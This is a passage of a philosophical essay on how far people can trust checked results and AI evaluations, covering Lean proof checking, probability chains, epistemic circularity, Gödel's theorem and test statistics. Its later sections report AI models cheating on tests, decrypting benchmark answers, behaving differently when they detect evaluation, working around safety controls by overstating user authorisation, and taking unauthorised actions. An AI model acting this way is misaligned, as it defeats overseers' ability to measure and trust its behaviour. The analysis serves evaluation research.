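Even a perfect kernel would not cover everything a user relies on. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, presents a nonsensical proof, short enough for a single screenshot, with a tick indicating that Lean had accepted it. The cause was a bug in how Lean handles text, not a fault in the kernel's rules. Exporting an important proof and checking it separately, as Lean's developers recommend, is therefore safer than relying on what appears on the screen.

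An AI system that has to prove something difficult might look for a bug in the proof checker instead. Breitner calls this worry theoretical, because he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, and models are now good at finding bugs in kernels, so it would be unwise to count on this lasting. A smaller kernel and several up-to-date checkers would make bugs much harder to exploit, even for a system that tries to cheat.

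### Whether Lean checked the right statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example of two lines of Lean code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the statement and somebody would recheck it. Mistakes that leave a statement true are more dangerous. If the Lean statement covered only exponents that are multiples of four, for instance, it would be a theorem that Fermat himself could have proved, and Lean would accept the proof. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough that any mathematician who knows Lean can rule out such a mistake by reading it.

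The statement about finite simple groups is much harder to read, because it depends on definitions of all the groups in the list. According to Xena, the essential definitions take up around 5,600 lines, most of them in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

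An accepted proof is evidence that the definitions are right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. But the kernel could still accept a proof if a faulty definition added something to the list that didn't belong there, because the theorem would be true, only weaker than the one people wanted. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

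OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. A reader who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily be misled without anyone having made a false statement.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, go further and argue that a Lean proof may give no confidence in the written proof it supposedly translates. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite. The proof settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formulated its results in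 Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, and that this task is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers can't solve.

Their warning is correct but limited in scope. If the formal statement is right, a Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written argument is wrong. For example, Lean confirmed the Unbalanced Group Theorem but not the published reasoning for it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that many intermediate results in Anthropic's proof differ from those in the articles it follows, but none of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error. The result about ambiguity concerns a single method that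 would have to work for every possible text. It doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading a particular statement and seeing what it means.

A person who accepts a computer-checked theorem needs to trust whoever confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, almost any mathematician could confirm this, as could the person themselves after a few hours with a Lean textbook.

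### No formal statement of honesty

The official wants to know that an AI system does not deceive its operators. To use a kernel for this, someone would first have to define that claim in a formal language, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Requiring that everything the system says be true would rule out honest mistakes, but would still let the system mislead people by saying only true things, or by saying nothing, like Kant's man with the suitcase. A better requirement would be that the system never tries to make its operators believe something it believes to be false. But then the specification has to define what it means for a very large collection of numbers to believe something or try to do something. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this, and a proof that used one definition would not convince someone who preferred another.

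The trust would therefore move to whoever wrote the definition. This is a much bigger problem for honesty than for Fermat's Last Theorem, which people have understood in the same way since the seventeenth century. The official couldn't judge a definition of honesty by reading it, and would have to choose between experts, like Goldman's novice. A successful proof wouldn't be evidence that the definition was right, as it partly is for the simple groups, because definitions that are too weak are easier to satisfy. A developer that wanted to sell the system would also have a reason to prefer a weak definition.

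Defenders of the method can reply that the official doesn't need a proof of honesty. Many narrower properties can be stated clearly in formal terms. A program that controls the system's access to files can come with a proof that it never releases a tax record without a valid request. Another can come with a proof that the system can't delete log entries. These proofs are about ordinary software around the AI system, so nobody has to define belief or deception. They hold even if the system is trying to deceive everyone, provided the trusted base is sound.

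In some cases, the official can also ask the system to prove its answers. Nobody had to find out whether Claude was honest before accepting its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, a department could let an AI system calculate benefit payments if it proved that each result followed from the legal formula and the claimant's data. A lawyer would have to confirm that the formal version of the formula matched the law, and somebody would have to vouch for the data, but both are familiar jobs.

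This reply seems right, and it covers more of what people use computers for than one might expect. But it does not cover a system that advises a claimant on whether to appeal, or one that summarises a long file for a minister. A summary can leave out the one fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true, and no one has a formal definition of a fair summary. For work like this, the official still has to decide whether to trust the system or find someone to read the file.

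## Does the end of a chain of checks matter?

Every chain of checks that doesn't loop back on itself ends with someone or something unchecked. People who disagree about whether trusting this last link requires evidence generally assume that the link matters a lot. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) argue that it matters very little in a long chain of merely probable reasons. Their mathematics is correct, but whether it helps the official depends on what the numbers stand for.

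### The term that Lewis left out

In a 1929 book, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that probabilities cannot rest on other probabilities forever. He thought that if one claim depends on a second, and the second on a third, we have to multiply their probabilities. Each is less than 1, so an endless chain would leave the first claim with a probability of zero. Lewis concluded that every chain must end in something certain. Hans Reichenbach disagreed, and argued with him about this for more than twenty years. Reichenbach thought that people have only an "elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Bertrand Russell made Lewis's argument in 1948, but admitted the mistake three weeks after Reichenbach wrote to him about it.

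The mistake was to forget that a claim can be true even when the reason for it is false. Call the top link of the official's chain A1, the next one down A2, and so on. Let α be the probability that a link is sound if the next one down is sound, and β the probability that it is sound if the next one down is not. To keep things simple, suppose that α and β are the same all the way down. Then

P(A1) = αP(A2) + β(1 − P(A2)) = β + (α − β)P(A2).

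Lewis had only the αP(A2) part. The same rule gives P(A2) in terms of P(A3), and substituting it produces

P(A1) = β + β(α − β) + (α − β)²P(A3).

After doing this all the way down a chain of n links, we get

P(A1) = β[1 + (α − β) + … + (α − β)ⁿ⁻²] + (α − β)ⁿ⁻¹P(An).

The probability of the last link, P(An), appears only in the final term. If α is greater than β and the difference is less than 1, this term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. The other terms form a geometric series whose sum approaches β/(1 − α + β). Lewis never believed that such a chain could give a probability other than zero, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove otherwise, but Reichenbach apparently had not tried by the time he died in 1953.

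Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate the result with bacteria that tend to inherit a trait from their mothers, using α = 0.99 and β = 0.04. The limit is then 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. One in every hundred sound links has an unsound link above it, and four in every hundred unsound links have a sound link above them, so the odds of soundness settle at four to one. Each extra link removes 5% of the remaining distance between the last link's probability and 0.8.

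The table gives the probability that the top link is sound when the last link has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. It also includes the case where β is zero.

| Links | β = 0.04, last link 0.9 | β = 0.04, last link 0.1 | β = 0, last link 0.9 | β = 0, last link 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.168 | 0.882 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 0.359 | 0.822 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.075 |
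| 100 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.333 | 0.037 |

With β = 0.04, the last link makes a large difference in a chain of three and almost none in a chain of a hundred. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". They don't claim that longer chains make the top link more probable. The influence of a good last link fades as much as that of a bad one, so someone with an excellent last link is better off with a short chain.

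Real chains of checks are probably much shorter than a hundred links. The official's chain, from the evaluator's report down to the manufacturer's computers, has about five links. With the same α and β, the report would be sound with probability 0.88 if the last link had a probability of 0.9, but only 0.23 if it had a probability of 0.1.

### What β means for the official

In the official's case, β is the chance that one link holds even though the link below it has failed. A bug in the scoring software might affect only a few answers and leave the overall result correct. An engineer might notice strange log entries and work around them. The evaluator might also be right by luck. If most systems of this kind are honest, a report that calls one honest will usually be true, even if the tests behind it were worthless. Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote Johan van Benthem's description of β as a "bonus",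 which a claim gets even if the reason offered for it is false.

A high β can therefore mean that the checks add little. The difference α − β measures how much we learn from a link about the one above it. When β is nearly as high as α, neither the last link nor the checks in between matter much. For example, almost everyone already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, so it would very probably be true even if Lean's kernel had a bug. The apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture had much less support apart from the kernel's approval, and it was discredited when the kernel turned out to be faulty.

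If β is zero, a link can be sound only if the one below it is sound, and Lewis was right to multiply the probabilities. If a hundred links with α = 0.99 sit above a last link that has a 0.9 probability of being sound, the top link's probability is about 0.33. If the last link's probability is 0.1, the top link's is about 0.04. The last link matters however long the chain is, in the sense that the top link is always nine times as likely to be sound in the first case as in the second. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks as the chain gets longer, but only because both fall towards zero.

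The last link matters most when the checks are nearly perfect. If α is 1 and β is 0, the top link is exactly as probable as the last one, however long the chain is. Thompson's compiler comes close to this, because its back door survived every rebuild. Even with α = 0.999 and β = 0.001, the probability at the top of a hundred-link chain is 0.83 if the last link's probability is 0.9, and 0.17 if it is 0.1. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that when α and β vary along the chain, the last link keeps some influence at any length if α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 quickly enough further down. In one of their examples, the probability at the top approaches three-eighths plus half the probability of the last link as the chain grows.

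People who try to shrink the trusted base deliberately build chains of this kind. They want every stage of a build to follow exactly from the one before it, so that no error can enter along the way. But this also means that an error at the bottom carries through to every later stage. They therefore have good reason to worry about a program of 357 bytes, and fading foundations does not remove that reason.

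### Where the two probabilities come from

The philosopher William Roche, who admires the book, points out that it shows how to get more justification out of justification that somebody already has, but not where justification comes from in the first place. The official can calculate that the top of a long chain is 80% likely to be sound, but only by trusting that α is 0.99 and β is 0.04 instead of trusting the last link.

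Many foundationalists would say that the official needs a reason to believe the numbers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains why with the example of someone who predicts Fred's early death from a line on his palm. Even if the speaker is right about the line, the prediction is unjustified unless the speaker also has reason to believe that lines on palms are related to how long people live. Similarly, the official needs to know both that the logs are sound and that sound logs make sound tests likely.

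Small errors in α and β can change the limit a lot. If the official knows only that α is between 0.98 and 0.99 and β is between 0.02 and 0.04, the limit could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. By contrast, moving the last link in the hundred-link chain from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the result by only half a percentage point. Someone with a chain that long would do better to check α and β than to check the last link.

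Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that such probabilities come from observation. A biologist can count how often bacteria have a trait when their mothers have it, and how often they have it when their mothers don't. A fairy tale in which mothers pass on the power to turn princes into frogs could use the same mathematics, but its probabilities would not come from observation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg admit that this won't convince a sceptic who doubts all perception, and say they are not trying to refute one.

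That is a good answer for bacteria, but the official would have more trouble, because measuring β requires cases in which the lower link is known to be bad. An evaluator could create some by planting errors in copies of the logs and seeing how often the tests still came out right. But finding out how often reports about deception are true when the tests behind them are faulty would require already knowing which systems deceive their operators. Whoever did the counting would also rely on instruments and records, which have their own chains of checks.

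Richard Fumerton had worried that every link between two reasons needs its own justification, so new regresses keep "mushrooming out". Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that we can treat α and β as claims with their own chains of support, and that distant foundations fade in this network too, under similar conditions. But calculating α this way requires further conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the tests are sound if the logs are sound and the engineers counted correctly. At any stage, then, we still have to take some numbers for granted.

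### A last link that can affect every other link

The official may also be wrong to assume that only neighbouring links affect each other directly. The formula for P(A1) holds even if distant links do so, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that foundations fade in that case too. They are right if they mean that changing the last link's probability while keeping α and β fixed hardly changes P(A1).

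But the official wants to know how likely the report is to be right if the last link turns out to be corrupt. The same formula gives that probability only if each link depends on its immediate neighbour and on nothing further down, which statisticians call the Markov condition. Atkinson and Peijnenburg assume this condition when they prove, in an appendix, that the last link's support for the top one dwindles.

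They also describe a case in which a simple chain breaks the condition. Birth control pills make thrombosis more likely, but they also prevent pregnancy, which increases the risk too. Someone who knew only whether a woman was pregnant would therefore miss the direct effect of the pills.

The difference can be very large. Suppose there are many chains of a hundred links. In a tenth of them, a dishonest supplier controls the last link and uses it to spoil every link above. The rest are honest chains, in which the last link is sound, α is 0.99, and β is 0.08. Someone who pooled all the chains and counted successes and failures well above the bottom would find almost exactly the familiar 0.99 and 0.04. The second figure is 0.04 because half of the unsound links are in honest chains, where 8% of them have a sound link above, and half are in spoiled chains, where none do. From the pooled figures,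 this person would correctly calculate that 80% of the top links are sound. But those figures don't show that the last link's influence has not faded at all, since the top link is sound in about 89% of the honest chains and in none of the others.

Accidental faults probably stay local more often than deliberate ones. A broken disk in one laboratory is unlikely to affect the engineers' judgement as well. But a developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator might control the logs, the access to the model and the answers to the evaluator's questions. The AI system could have a similar effect if it behaved differently whenever it detected a test, because every test would then be misleading in the same direction. For claims about honesty, the official most needs to rule out these cases, and fading foundations does not help with them.

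### What foundationalists, coherentists and infinitists can make of it

A foundationalist can accept all of the mathematics. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* discusses an earlier version of the bacteria example, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.02, in which the probability of the trait is two-thirds. Someone who works this out has inferred it from the two given numbers and has not justified it by an endless series of reasons. The numbers can rest on basic beliefs, such as what a biologist saw through a microscope. Atkinson and Peijnenburg respond that α and β are unlike traditional basic beliefs because they only describe what to expect if something else is true, but they don't want to argue over the word "foundationalism". The foundationalist must give up Lewis's claim that every chain of probabilities has to end in a certainty, but many foundationalists never held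 it.

Coherentists have found it hard to explain how justification can arise from a whole set of beliefs instead of passing from one belief to the next. The calculation gives them an explanation, since in a very long chain the probability at the top comes almost entirely from the α's and β's together, and hardly at all from the last link. But the fairy tale about the frogs is as coherent as the biology, so coherentists still need to explain why observed numbers are better than invented ones.

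Infinitists seem to gain the most, because the calculation shows that an endless chain of reasons can give a claim a definite probability. But Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, object that someone can calculate the result without having the reasons. They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but cannot understand some of the concepts in the reasons those probabilities are assigned to. Carl can calculate the right probability for a belief, but those reasons don't help justify his holding it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggested to them that very distant reasons contribute so little that nobody needs to have them available. Podlaskowski and Smith reply that something unavailable to a person is not a reason for that person, so the chain of reasons would no longer be infinite.

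This seems a serious problem for infinitism, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know when to stop checking. Ancient sceptics said that any stopping point would be arbitrary. Atkinson and Peijnenburg can answer that it is reasonable to stop once the remaining links could not change the result by more than we care about. If α = 0.99, β = 0.04 and the Markov condition holds, 78 links are enough to fix the probability at the top to within one percentage point, even if the last link is certainly sound or certainly corrupt. With the official's five links, that probability could still be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.96, so the official can't stop there because the rest makes no difference, and needs some other reason to trust the last link.

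## Can a source show that it is reliable?

Before a good track record, one of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list, can be a reason to trust the last link in a chain, somebody has to find out which of the source's past answers were right. If nothing else can check the source, they will have to use the source itself. Thomas Reid, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, compared this with trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, which doesn't help because a liar would also say yes.

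### Perception and the fuel gauge

William Alston, who named epistemic circularity, used sense perception as his main example. To show that perception is reliable, someone could collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking or listening, count how many were true, and infer how often perception is right. But checking each belief would also depend on perception. To find out whether somebody was right that there was a cup on the table, for example, they would have to look at the table or ask someone who had.

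The argument that perception is reliable is circular in the sense that anyone who had to defend its premises for long enough would end up appealing to the reliability of perception. It isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston thought that memory, introspection and reasoning were in the same position.

Alston thought that an argument from a source's own track record could still justify the belief that the source is reliable. If perception is in fact reliable, and if people can have justified beliefs without first establishing that their sources are reliable, then the entries in perception's record are justified and the conclusion follows by ordinary induction. But Alston pointed out that a believer in crystal balls could also argue that, if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a record compiled by gazing supports its reliability.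 The argument therefore does not help people distinguish sources like perception from sources like crystal balls, which is usually why they ask whether a source is reliable.

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel gave a more everyday example. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has no evidence that it does. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she notes that it was right this time. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings and no mistakes, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

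Each step looks harmless, but Roxanne would have recorded the same perfect score if the gauge had been stuck on "full" the whole time. Most philosophers agree that she has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability. She needs an independent check, and Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* mentions the obvious one, which is to put a dipstick in the tank and compare.

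Barnett distinguishes Roxanne's method from simply asking the source whether it is reliable. His example is Raymond, who visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would always say this, and a fool would say it half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, the answer should raise his confidence that he has met a knight from a third to two-fifths. His confidence rises only because the stranger is now less likely to be a fool, and he still has no reason to think the stranger is a knight rather than a knave.

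A source's own answers can help expose its random errors, but not its systematic ones. Goldman made a similar point about eyesight. If people's eyes failed at random, their visual beliefs would contradict one another and they would notice, but consistent errors shared by everyone would be much harder to detect. An official who asks an AI system whether it deceives its operators is in Raymond's position, and has more to fear from systematic deception than from random error.

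### Cohen's dilemma

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects far more than fuel gauges. He considered the principle that people can gain knowledge from a source only if they know the source is reliable. The principle sounds reasonable, but it is difficult either to accept or to reject.

Suppose people can learn from a source only if they already know that it is reliable. Then Roxanne can't learn anything from the gauge until she knows that it is reliable, and she can't know that until she knows that some of its readings were right. She could check them with the dipstick, but only if she already knew that her eyes were reliable, which she would need another source to confirm. Because people have a limited number of sources, she would eventually have to use one that she hadn't yet confirmed. Ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion.

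If we reject the principle, people can learn from a source before they know that it is reliable, but then it is hard to say what Roxanne did wrong. In a quicker example from Cohen, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it is not a white table under red light. The inference is valid, since a red table isn't a white one. But a white table under red light would have looked just the same, so this seems much too easy a way to rule out trick lighting.

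Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, shows what follows if people can know that the table is red without knowing anything about the lighting. Suppose someone learns from a thermometer that the temperature is 73 degrees. They can also see that the thermometer reads 73, so they can deduce that the reading is correct and that the landlord has not rigged the thermometer to give a false one. If they know the temperature but not this, then people can fail to know something that they have correctly deduced from things they know. Melchior concludes that we have to accept this, accept that reliability is easy to know, or become sceptics. A second thermometer could confirm the first, but Melchior thinks this would not help, because somebody could then ask whether the two are reliable together, and answering that would take a third.

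### What the ways out cost

Defenders of process reliabilism, the theory Kappel used to explain trust, can accept Roxanne's conclusion because every process she used was reliable. But they must then count plainly bad reasoning as good whenever the gauge happens to work.

Briesen thinks that reliabilists can do better. They can describe what Roxanne did as confirming a source with its own output, which is an unreliable process because people who used it on broken gauges would approve of those too. This gives the right answer about Roxanne, but the answer depends on how we describe the process. She was also reading a good gauge and generalising from a long record, and both of those are reliable. Briesen admits that reliabilists need a principled way to choose between such descriptions, but says that they needed one anyway. He also concedes that, although people's beliefs about the world can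 be justified, any defence of the claim that those beliefs are justified would be circular. He thinks it is enough that the beliefs are justified. That may be enough for a theory of justification, but the official wants to know which sources are reliable.

Crispin Wright's notion of entitlement gives people no reason to think that perception is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem: entitlement doesn't explain what is wrong with circular arguments, since someone already entitled to trust perception could apparently collect evidence of its reliability in Alston's way.

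Other philosophers, including Peter Markie and James Pryor, have suggested that circular arguments fail only for someone who already doubts the source. A person who suspects that their colour vision is faulty can't remove the suspicion by looking at more colours, because the suspicion undermines all their beliefs about colours. This is surely right about doubters, but Roxanne has never questioned the gauge and has nobody to persuade, and she still isn't justified in concluding that it is reliable.

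Barnett's simpler explanation is that Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed a gauge she had no reason to think reliable. He argues that circularity adds no further problem. But his principle conflicts with the default entitlement that Reid and Burge defended, and if it also applies to perception and memory, it may lead back to scepticism.

All of these positions have problems, but most of the problems concern perception, memory and reasoning as a whole, which we have no independent way to check. People can ask for independent evidence about a fuel gauge, an evaluator or an AI system without doubting everything at once. That evidence will depend on somebody's eyesight, but the official and the evaluator don't disagree about eyesight. It therefore seems reasonable to hold particular instruments and experts to something like Barnett's standard while leaving the argument about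 perception unsettled.

### Gödel's second theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is an exact result about whether a formal system can prove its own consistency. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In modern form, the theorem is as follows. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence that expresses, using a standard coding of proofs as numbers, that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. Then T does not prove Con(T).

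The word "standard" is needed because logicians have found artificial ways of expressing consistency that let a system prove it. The condition that T is consistent is more important, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. A proof of Con(T) in T would therefore show that T is inconsistent. This is worse than asking Reid's man whether he is honest, because an honest man can say that he is, while a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

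Mathematicians can prove a theory consistent by using a different system. Set theory, for example, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but anyone who doubted arithmetic would presumably doubt set theory more. The developers of Lean's verified kernel had to assume the consistency of set theory for the same reason. Mathematicians still have good reasons to believe that arithmetic is consistent, including a clear idea of the numbers it describes and a very long record of use without a contradiction. But those reasons are not a proof from arithmetic alone.

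### Accurate, trusted and as capable as a human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's method to AI systems to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a human can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

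The proof concerns the problem of deciding whether a computer program always halts, whatever input it gets. Call the AI system A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes two inputs. One is a program P, and the other is a step-by-step record of A examining P. G then does the following:

1. It checks that the record shows steps that A could really take when examining P. If not, G halts.
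2. It looks at the verdict at the end of the record. Unless A concluded that P always halts, G halts.
3. If A did conclude that, G runs P with P and the record as its inputs, and returns a different answer from the one P gives.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G always halts. G's first two steps take a limited time, and G reaches the third only when A has concluded that P always halts, which must be true if A is accurate.

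A cannot reach the same verdict and remain accurate. If it did, someone could give G two inputs, G itself and a record of A reaching that verdict. G would then have to run itself on the same inputs and return an answer different from its own, which no program can do. G would instead call itself forever, so A's verdict would be false. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know" to a problem that people who trust it can solve, so it does not reason at human level.

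People have the advantage over A here because they assume that A is accurate. This takes no special insight, and another AI system that made the same assumption could draw the same conclusion about G. If A is not accurate, that conclusion may be false. A itself can't safely make the assumption, which is why the result resembles Gödel's. A's developers could teach it the answer about G, but that would create a new system, with a new G that it couldn't solve.

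The definitions are strict. A single wrong answer among infinitely many makes a system inaccurate, and a single missed problem puts it below human level. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a less strict version, in which the system gives probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. Even then, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, and the system always declines to give a verdict on it.

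But the troublesome programs in these proofs refer to the AI system that is judging them, and few users would ask about such programs. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem does not show that the system would fail at any ordinary task, or that people can't measure how often it makes mistakes. The theorem applies whether trust comes from proofs or tests, so it does not count against tests specifically. An official who wants a system to calculate benefits with very few errors can largely ignore the theorem.

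### Thermometers before there was a standard

Roxanne can use a dipstick because others have already worked out how to measure depth. The first people to make a new kind of instrument have no such help. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang (2004) studied how scientists dealt with this problem when developing thermometers.

A mercury thermometer shows the temperature correctly only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this means comparing mercury's volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Comparing mercury with other liquids did not settle the matter. Instrument makers could set mercury and alcohol thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but in between, when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read only about 44.

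In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without first deciding which substance expanded evenly. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another whenever they measured the same thing. This assumes little more than that a body has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed the test. Well above the boiling point of water, those made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees, because the glass expanded too, and not always by the same amount. Air thermometers did much better, and their readings hardly changed when Regnault varied the density of the air inside them. Air also expands so much more than glass that the type of glass makes little difference.

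Agreement of this kind is a weaker test than comparison with a standard. If all air expanded a little less per degree at high temperatures, every air thermometer would show the same wrong reading, and Regnault's test would not have revealed the error. He knew this and treated agreement as necessary for a good thermometer, but did not claim that it was sufficient. Later in the century, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance, and comparison with his scale showed that air thermometers shared a small error.

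Still, Regnault learned something that Roxanne did not, because his test could give a bad result and hers could not, whatever state her gauge was in. Mercury, which many earlier scientists had favoured, came out worse. Chang thinks that measurement in general improves like this. People first judged heat by touch, and accepted simple instruments because these mostly agreed with touch. They then used the instruments to correct touch, for example when the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. At each stage people relied on something they could not yet justify, and using it sometimes showed them where it was wrong.

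### How much a clean record shows

Suppose now that the evaluator can mark answers reliably and that a system passes every test. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. To show at this level that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure.

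Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the more extreme requirement that software controlling some passenger aircraft is supposed to meet, which is to fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours of flight. By the same rule, showing this by testing a single copy would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. They also showed that someone whose only evidence is that a system has run for a certain time without failure should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. Careful design and good results with similar software provide some further evidence, but they argued that it was not nearly enough to show that software meets the requirement.

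Computers can run many short tests of an AI system at once, so three million trials may be practical if each takes a few seconds, but less so if each takes a day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit with about 4,100 investigations. If 4,100 independent trials had turned up no case of some behaviour, its rate could still be as high as one in 1,400, or roughly 700 cases in a million uses. The real audit deliberately puts the model in difficult situations, which makes it more likely than a random sample to find faults but also means its results don't translate directly into rates in ordinary use.

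Rare misbehaviour does occur in practice. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a random sample of 4,100 has about a two in three chance of missing it.

A system that wanted to get past its evaluators could misbehave so rarely that they would be unlikely to notice. To test whether its models could do this, Anthropic instructed them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 took the action less than 1% of the time when the instructions included a random string or a procedure for making a random choice. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, and neither did any other model that Anthropic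 tested this way. This is reassuring for now, but Anthropic observes that a model that aimed at 1% and acted even less often would be harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble the system's later use. This assumption is usually safe for a thermometer, because mercury expands the same way during calibration as it does later. It is much less safe for AI models, which can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

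In March, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported cases in which a model that was supposed to search the web for obscure facts recognised the test and decrypted its answers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

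Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to see friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the translations indicated that the model had recognised a fake environment and taken an unauthorised action anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. These cases came from an early version of the model, and mostly from conversations that Anthropic had already flagged as worrying, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

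*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount the audit's results.

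The method has some of Roxanne's problem as well. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, the investigator that examined the model's internal activity was itself a version of Claude, and Claude also sorted the findings before people reviewed them. Anthropic checked for favouritism and found that Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour better when told that Claude was responsible, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. That check would not reveal a blind spot that the investigator and the model shared.

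A more direct approach is to change what the model is told about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, but the drop from 34% to 7% is large enough to take seriously.

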